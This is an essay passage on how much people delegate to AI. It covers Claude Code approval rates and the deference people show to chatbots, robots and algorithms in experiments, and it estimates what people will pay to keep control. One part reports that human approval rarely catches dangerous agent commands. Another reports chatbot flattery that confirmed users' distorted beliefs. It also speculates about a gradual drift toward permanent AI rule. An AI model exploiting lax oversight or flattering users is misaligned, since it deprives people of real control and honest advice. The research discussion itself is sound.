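Some people also have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults, 44% used it for work and 31% said their job required it, so up to 70% of those who used it for work may have had to. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the survey report, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults, so frequent use does not seem to remove people's worries.

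### Letting an agent work unattended

Researchers can observe how much people delegate to AI in software development, instead of relying on what people say they do. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes software by editing files and running commands. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default, but they could tell it to go ahead without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents built on Anthropic's models. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

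Experience may not be the only cause of this difference. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from users gradually changing the settings to suit themselves.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. This is partly a side effect of automatic approval, since someone who reviews each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But it also shows that experienced users were still paying attention and kept the power to stop the agent, even though they no longer decided each step in advance.

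According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the agents' actions carried little risk and were reversible. A programmer who dislikes an agent's change to a file can usually restore the old version, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would delegate irreversible decisions.

### What an approval is worth

Users who approve each action may have less control than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users grant 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also grant nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to care much more about what the agent sets out to do than about the individual commands it uses.

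Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one harmless permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers could block the command, but only 13.6% did. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose.

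An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company is arguing for its own product. On August 14, Anthropic made the check the default in new sessions for most individual and team subscribers, so it now reviews each action in place of the user. Users can switch back to manual approval, and those who had already chosen a setting kept it. The other subscribers affected were moved to automated approval without having to choose it.

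Figures on delegation partly reflect what companies choose for their users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that this does not follow automatically from its abilities. If sessions with manual approval become rare over the next year, that will not show that users' views about control have changed.

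Teams that build AI products are more cautious, at least formally. Notion, a software company, ran a survey of AI engineering with the investment firm Amplify Partners and the cloud company Vercel, collecting 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Among respondents using agents, 90% let them change data as well as read it, up from 52% a year earlier.

| What respondents let their agents do | Share |
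|---|---|
| Only read data | 10% |
| Write data with a human in the loop | 65% |
| Write data with full autonomy | 25% |

Other developers report similar limits. In a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in May, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot (Meyers, 2026, *85% Reject an AI Boss*).

The engineers' caution looks practical. When asked where agents fail or frustrate them most, 61% named hallucinations, false statements that AI models present as fact. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) adds that engineers have not agreed on how to monitor agents or set limits for them. Many would probably drop the approval step if agents became reliable enough, and 56% expected agents to make purchases without approval within five years. The 65% figure also doesn't measure how carefully the humans in the loop check. If they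 behave like Anthropic's testers, the 65% may differ little from the 25% in practice.

### Asking a chatbot how to live

Decisions about relationships, or about right and wrong, are closer than file edits to the decisions people say they want to keep for humans. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people hand such decisions to a chatbot. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and did not read users' messages themselves.

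The researchers looked for three kinds of risk to a user's independence. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. The user could hand over a moral judgment, such as whether they are a good person. Or the user could hand over a decision or action that depends on their values, such as what to write to a partner. The last two are forms of delegation, but the first need not involve any.

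Severe cases of each kind made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software. These percentages include cases of distorted beliefs, so they overstate how often people handed decisions to AI.

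In some of the severe cases, users asked the chatbot for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. They consider their estimates a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

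In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Flattery may also explain it, since the chatbot often agreed emphatically with users in the conversations that distorted their beliefs. People also rate a message before they know how the advice will turn out, and those who leave ratings may not be typical users.

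The ratings are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people regard every personal decision as sacred. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, people who merely considered a taboo trade felt tainted and wanted to make up for it. A user who felt that way about letting a chatbot settle a moral question would be unlikely to give a thumbs-up. But the ratings come only from people who chose to use Claude. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralize AI use it less, so those most likely to hold such decisions sacred may be mostly missing from the data.

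### Following advice that is wrong

Following a machine's good advice makes sense, so researchers often test whether people still exercise judgment by giving them bad advice. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an early and well-known example that used a fake fire. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room, in some cases after first going into the wrong room and circling. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed toward an exit at the back instead of the marked one people had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it navigate badly.

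That result may not apply to a building full of people. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The volunteers in the original experiment had no crowd to follow and got directions only from the robot.

Alan Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, later helped study AI advice on whether to kill, a decision that many people want to reserve for humans. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone war. They saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

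When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed identifications at random at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some judgment of their own.

Their deference was also more reasonable than it looks. The robot described itself as fallible but programmed for the task, and participants received no feedback on who had been right. Someone who is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is more accurate should switch whenever it disagrees. Still, the robot had stressed that the decision was theirs. They had the kind of final say that keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous, yet random recommendations often determined what they decided.

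*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a more realistic test of 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets had to decide how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When advised to minimize total deaths, 49% of those with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their answer. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

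The cadets did not think they were obeying the robot. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. Perhaps the advice reminded them of something they cared about. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts.

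Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much. Giving good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People who say they would never trust a machine's moral judgment may therefore be influenced by it about as much as by a person's.

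### When chatbots replace thinking

Recent experiments have found that people also defer to chatbots when nothing is urgent. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's judgment as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to help with their own reasoning.

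In the first experiment, participants solved logic puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. These participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
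| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31% |

Access to a chatbot raises people's accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. On these figures, people do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Even uncritical reliance can therefore be worthwhile, and people may be sensible to give up independence for accuracy. But they don't seem to know what they are giving up. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though it was wrong about half the time.

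In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested people on questions where deferring to AI was not sensible. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, which their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another, AI advice cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

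Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and answered 17% of questions correctly instead of 10%. Advice had just as strong an effect when participants had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. These experiments show how readily people accept an answer, but they don't show how readily people would give up a decision that matters to them, because few people care about the color of a cartoon turtle.

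### When people stop trusting a machine

People can also be too quick to reject a machine. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes prefer human judgment, even when the algorithm does better on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in a 2015 series of forecasting experiments. People tend to be more forgiving of a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes.

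Whether people see an AI's mistakes may help explain why some experiments find too much trust in AI and others too little. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic questions with an AI adviser. For some students, the adviser was always wrong at first, and in one experiment they learned the correct answer after each conversation. When this adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In a second experiment, nobody told the students the correct answers, and an adviser's record of bad advice made no difference to how persuasive it was.

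Even with feedback, the adviser still persuaded 61% of the students in the fifth conversation, after it had made four consecutive errors. Jones and colleagues had chosen a question each student was unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, so the adviser's influence was smaller than 61% suggests. They also note that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and may never learn whether the answer was right. Algorithm aversion may therefore be rarer in ordinary use than in experiments that reveal every mistake.

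Neither kind of behavior suggests a sacred value. Someone who thinks only humans may make the decision would refuse the algorithm even before it made a mistake.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found, in a 2018 paper, that people became much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. People seem to want some say over the result, but a very small say may satisfy them. An AI government that let citizens make minor changes to its decisions might meet less resistance than one that allowed none, even if the changes had almost no effect.

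### What people give up when they delegate

The evidence above mostly concerns particular decisions, which people can delegate while keeping final authority. Parliaments, for example, delegate many decisions to central banks but keep the power to change the laws that created those banks.

Handing a decision to AI is evidence against someone holding human control sacred only if they think that decision is one humans must never hand over. The 2019 evangelical statement, for example, has a rule against ceding moral responsibility to AI. A signatory who let a chatbot decide whether to forgive a relative would arguably be breaking that rule, but one who let an agent rename files would not.

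None of the studies of delegation asked people which decisions they held sacred, so the studies cannot show how often people break their own rules. A researcher could ask chatbot users which decisions a human must always make, then, with their permission, look at their conversations over the next few months. If people often handed over decisions they had called non-negotiable, that would be good evidence that human control is a pseudo-sacred value.

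Even that result would need careful interpretation, because people can give something up without noticing. Shaw told Dolan that people often slip into cognitive surrender without realizing it. People get angry when someone proposes trading away a sacred value, but a permission request from a coding agent does not look like a trade. The user is busy, the last 50 requests were harmless, and clicking "yes" is faster than reading the request. A person who would furiously reject an offer to be governed by AI might feel no anger while handing over one small decision after another.

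Reversible steps can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them, a loss that calculators and search engines had not caused. In the engineering survey, 29% of respondents named skill erosion as the most negative effect of using AI in development. Losing skills could make an off-switch harder to use, even if most people consider human control sacred.

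Researchers could separate convenience from a willingness to give up authority by making the delegation permanent. They could offer people two versions of an AI system that manages their savings, both with the same expected return, one that they can cancel at any time and one that they can never cancel. If people accepted both about equally often, being able to reverse the decision would matter little to them. If many accepted the first and refused the second, their everyday use of AI would be very weak evidence of whether they would accept permanent AI rule. Some would refuse the second version only because they might need the money or because the system might get worse, so the researchers would have to guarantee access to the savings and the quality of the service.

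## What people will pay to keep a decision, and how refusals weaken

A sacred value has no price, so experiments can directly test whether people hold control sacred by letting them sell it. Economists have run such experiments for more than a decade, mostly to find out why investors and managers delegate less than they should. When participants keep a decision even though someone else would probably earn them more, they are paying for control, and researchers can measure how much.

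### The price of betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) has the clearest design, whose steps are described in the 2012 working paper. Participants previewed 20 logic questions, ten from a quiz they would take and ten from a quiz an anonymous partner would take. They estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly, and the payment rules rewarded honest estimates. They learned only after that that they would choose between pairs of bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered one question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly.

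Here is how an imaginary participant might choose:

| Her estimate for herself | Her estimate for her partner | Expected cost of betting on herself | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | None (she gains $1) | Herself |
| 55% | 58% | $0.60 | Herself |
| 50% | 55% | $1 | Herself |
| 50% | 60% | $2 | Her partner |

She will give up $1 to control her own winnings but not $2, so she values that control at somewhere between $1 and $2. If she held it sacred, she would bet on herself every time, even when she had a 5% chance of winning, her partner had a 95% chance, and betting on herself would cost her $18.

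Asking participants for estimates first separates a preference for control from overconfidence. Participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money and followed their own estimates, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings, or $0.62 to $1.19 in the working paper. More than 80% of participants behaved as if they put a fixed price on control. The most common price was zero, more than a quarter had a positive price, and some people paid to avoid control. Extreme prices were rare, so almost nobody treated control over a $20 bet as sacred.

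Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a similar premium with a different method. Participants first stated the minimum effort an agent would have to make before they would delegate a decision about a project. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. Participants later valued the gambles that resulted from each option, with no decision attached, and valued the one from delegating about 17% more. So if keeping the decision gave them a gamble worth $100, they would delegate only for a gamble worth at least about $117.

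### Paying to keep a decision from AI

When people don't have to give anything up for human control, they usually choose it. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that strong majorities in six countries preferred human decision-makers in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether applicants had rights such as an appeal to a human, and the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Involving a human raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system by 27 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The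 two effects were statistically indistinguishable.

On average, job seekers gave human involvement about as much weight as a large gain in accuracy. But the average doesn't show whether some of them would insist on a human at any error rate. Someone who always picked the system with a human in it would show an effect of 50 points in this design, because in many pairs both systems involved a human or neither did. The 27-point effect could therefore mean that everyone had a moderate preference, or that 54% of job seekers would never choose AI alone over a human and the other 46% did not care. To tell these apart, researchers would need to offer each person a series of steadily worse human-run systems.

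Job seekers also valued the right to appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. This suggests that they partly valued having a say for its own sake, although Wang and colleagues note that job seekers may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that often erred. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody could reject both systems.

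In other experiments, people gave up better results to stay in charge. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a negotiation preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them over an AI delegate that performed better. The researchers call this a control premium, but they inferred it afterward from participants' comments. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied how much money people would gain or lose by ceding control to an algorithm. Information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost more than keeping it, but they still used it less than they should have.

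Not everyone will pay to keep AI out of decisions. In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), people paid more for an algorithm's stock forecasts than for those of experts or peers, though its forecasts were no better. But people who buy advice still make the decision themselves, so this second result shows trust in algorithms more than willingness to be governed by them.

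A concrete benefit seems to change many people's answers. Schaap, a researcher quoted in Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, found that in specific situations people's general objections to algorithms "suddenly fall away" and they focus on what they stand to gain. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* lists price, accuracy, stakes and speed among the things that matter most. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents and found that people who expected to save money wanted more automation. Many still wanted to keep oversight or the final say. The researchers asked what people would pay for the AI service, but not what they would accept to give up the final say.

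### What a $20 bet cannot show

A person might sell control of a quiz bet for a dollar but refuse to sell their vote for a million. Someone's willingness to sell one decision therefore shows only that they don't hold that decision sacred. We also can't apply the 8% to 15% premium to humanity's final authority, because Bartling and colleagues found that people valued decision rights more when more money was at stake, and no laboratory can offer stakes close to those of humanity's future.

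The participants also sold only one decision and kept all their other rights. Permanent AI rule would take away the right to make later decisions, including the decision to end that rule.

Small stakes could also lead us to overestimate how much people want to keep control, because keeping control of a quiz bet takes no effort, but governing does. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, found that people were more willing to let someone else choose an investment when they would otherwise have to think the choice through.

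### Small steps

People can give up in small steps what they would refuse to give up all at once. In a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser, only 17% of California homeowners agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yard. Of those asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject, 76% agreed to the large one. Later studies found much smaller effects on average, but people do seem somewhat more willing to accept a large request after a small one.

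Small risks also add up. Suppose each new delegation to AI has a 1% chance of being impossible to undo. After 20 delegations, the chance that at least one is permanent is 18%, and after 70 it is about 50%. Someone who would refuse a single delegation with a 50% risk might still accept each of those 70.

People can also find it hard to tell whether a step is reversible. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A minister may keep the right to overrule an AI system, but has little basis for using it if the system selects the options and describes their costs.

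The experiments support the separate parts of this account. That the parts would combine to cost humanity its final authority is conjecture.

### Token powers

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested how much control people need before they will accept an algorithm. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76% did when they could adjust each by up to 10 percentiles.

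The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Two percentiles is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, but letting people adjust the forecasts by that much persuaded almost as many of them to use the model as letting them adjust by ten. Participants who could not adjust the forecasts made larger errors and earned less, because fewer of them used the model. A third study found that people who had adjusted the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

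One explanation is that people want to have a part in producing the result, even a small one. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests this desire could explain both these findings and people's willingness to pay for control.

The hiring experiment produced similar evidence. In one version, a human made the final decision but saw only the applicants the AI had let through, so nobody reviewed the ones it rejected. This version was still about nine-tenths as appealing as one in which the AI only made suggestions (25.7 points against 28.7).

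Neither experiment involved political authority, and people may look harder at a token power when more depends on it.

### Private gains and shared losses

Whoever delegates to AI often gets the benefit, while everyone shares the harm. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, each can save $1 million by handing its management to AI. Each handover weakens human institutions, which costs every company $2,000, or $2 million in total. A company that delegates gains $1 million and bears only $2,000 of the harm it causes. If all 1,000 delegate, each gains $1 million but loses $2 million, so it ends up $1 million worse off. A company that holds out alone does even worse, because it still loses nearly $2 million and saves nothing.

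Some evidence suggests that people avoid learning about the harm an AI system does when they profit from using it. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalized borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations.

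A sacred value could protect people here where a strong preference could not, because someone with a rule against taking part refuses however small their own contribution would be. But the rule helps only if they recognize that it forbids the act, and someone buying management software may not see the purchase as giving up human authority.

Competitors who hold back may fall behind, but they don't always. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a market experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Algorithms that keep prices high when every firm uses them can make a market more competitive when only some do, and not using one can be profitable. The pressure to keep up is probably strongest in war, where falling behind can be fatal. This is consistent with the nine-country survey on military AI, in which people who saw more risk in AI were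 more supportive of its military use.

### Objections that faded and one that lasted

Earlier moral objections to new practices show that such refusals can disappear within a generation or persist for decades.

In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance put a price on human life and gambled against God's will. *Morals and Markets* (1979), by the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, describes how insurers and sympathetic clergy came to present it as a father's duty to his family. The value of policies in force grew from about $5 million in 1840 to roughly $2 billion in 1870. There were no opinion polls to track attitudes, and other changes also helped the industry grow, including city life, which left widows with fewer relatives nearby, and laws that protected payouts from creditors. Still, insurers and clergy had redescribed a trade of life for money as a way to protect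 one's children, much as experimenters reword taboo trade-offs.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) won acceptance faster. According to the science writer Robin Marantz Henig, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought such techniques were against God's will. In August 1978, weeks after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, Gallup found 60% in favor and 28% opposed. By 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. Yet only 49% said the same of destroying human embryos, which IVF often involves, so people can accept a practice while objecting to one of its usual consequences. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF.

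Opposition to genetically modified food has lasted. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61% of Europeans disagreed that its development should be encouraged. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that such food is worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64% of Americans in their sample opposed it, and that 71% of those opponents said they would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. But more than 90% of the corn and soybeans that American farmers plant are genetically modified, so many of these people presumably eat such food despite their opposition.

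Several features separate the cases:

| | Life insurance | IVF | Modified food | Everyday use of AI | Permanent AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear benefit to the user | Yes | Yes | Little at first | Yes | Depends on the terms |
| Serves something already sacred | Family | Having children | Not obviously | Sometimes | Perhaps, if it prevents a war |
| Objectors can abstain | Yes | Yes | With effort | Often | No |
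| People can stop later | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | No |

Three cases cannot show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Medicine is a useful comparison because it uses roughly the same technology. Diabetics have used insulin from genetically modified bacteria since 1982 with little public objection. This suggests that the benefit to the user matters more than any general aversion to genetic modification, although people may also feel differently about medicine than about food.

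Objections to everyday use of AI may well fade, as they did with life insurance and IVF. Permanent AI rule could bring benefits as large as a cure for cancer, but people who objected to it could not opt out, as they could with the other two. They also could not see the result before deciding, whereas the public could see a healthy baby before making up its mind about IVF. People could try AI rule for ten years with a right to end it, but they would then be judging an arrangement in which humans still had the final say.
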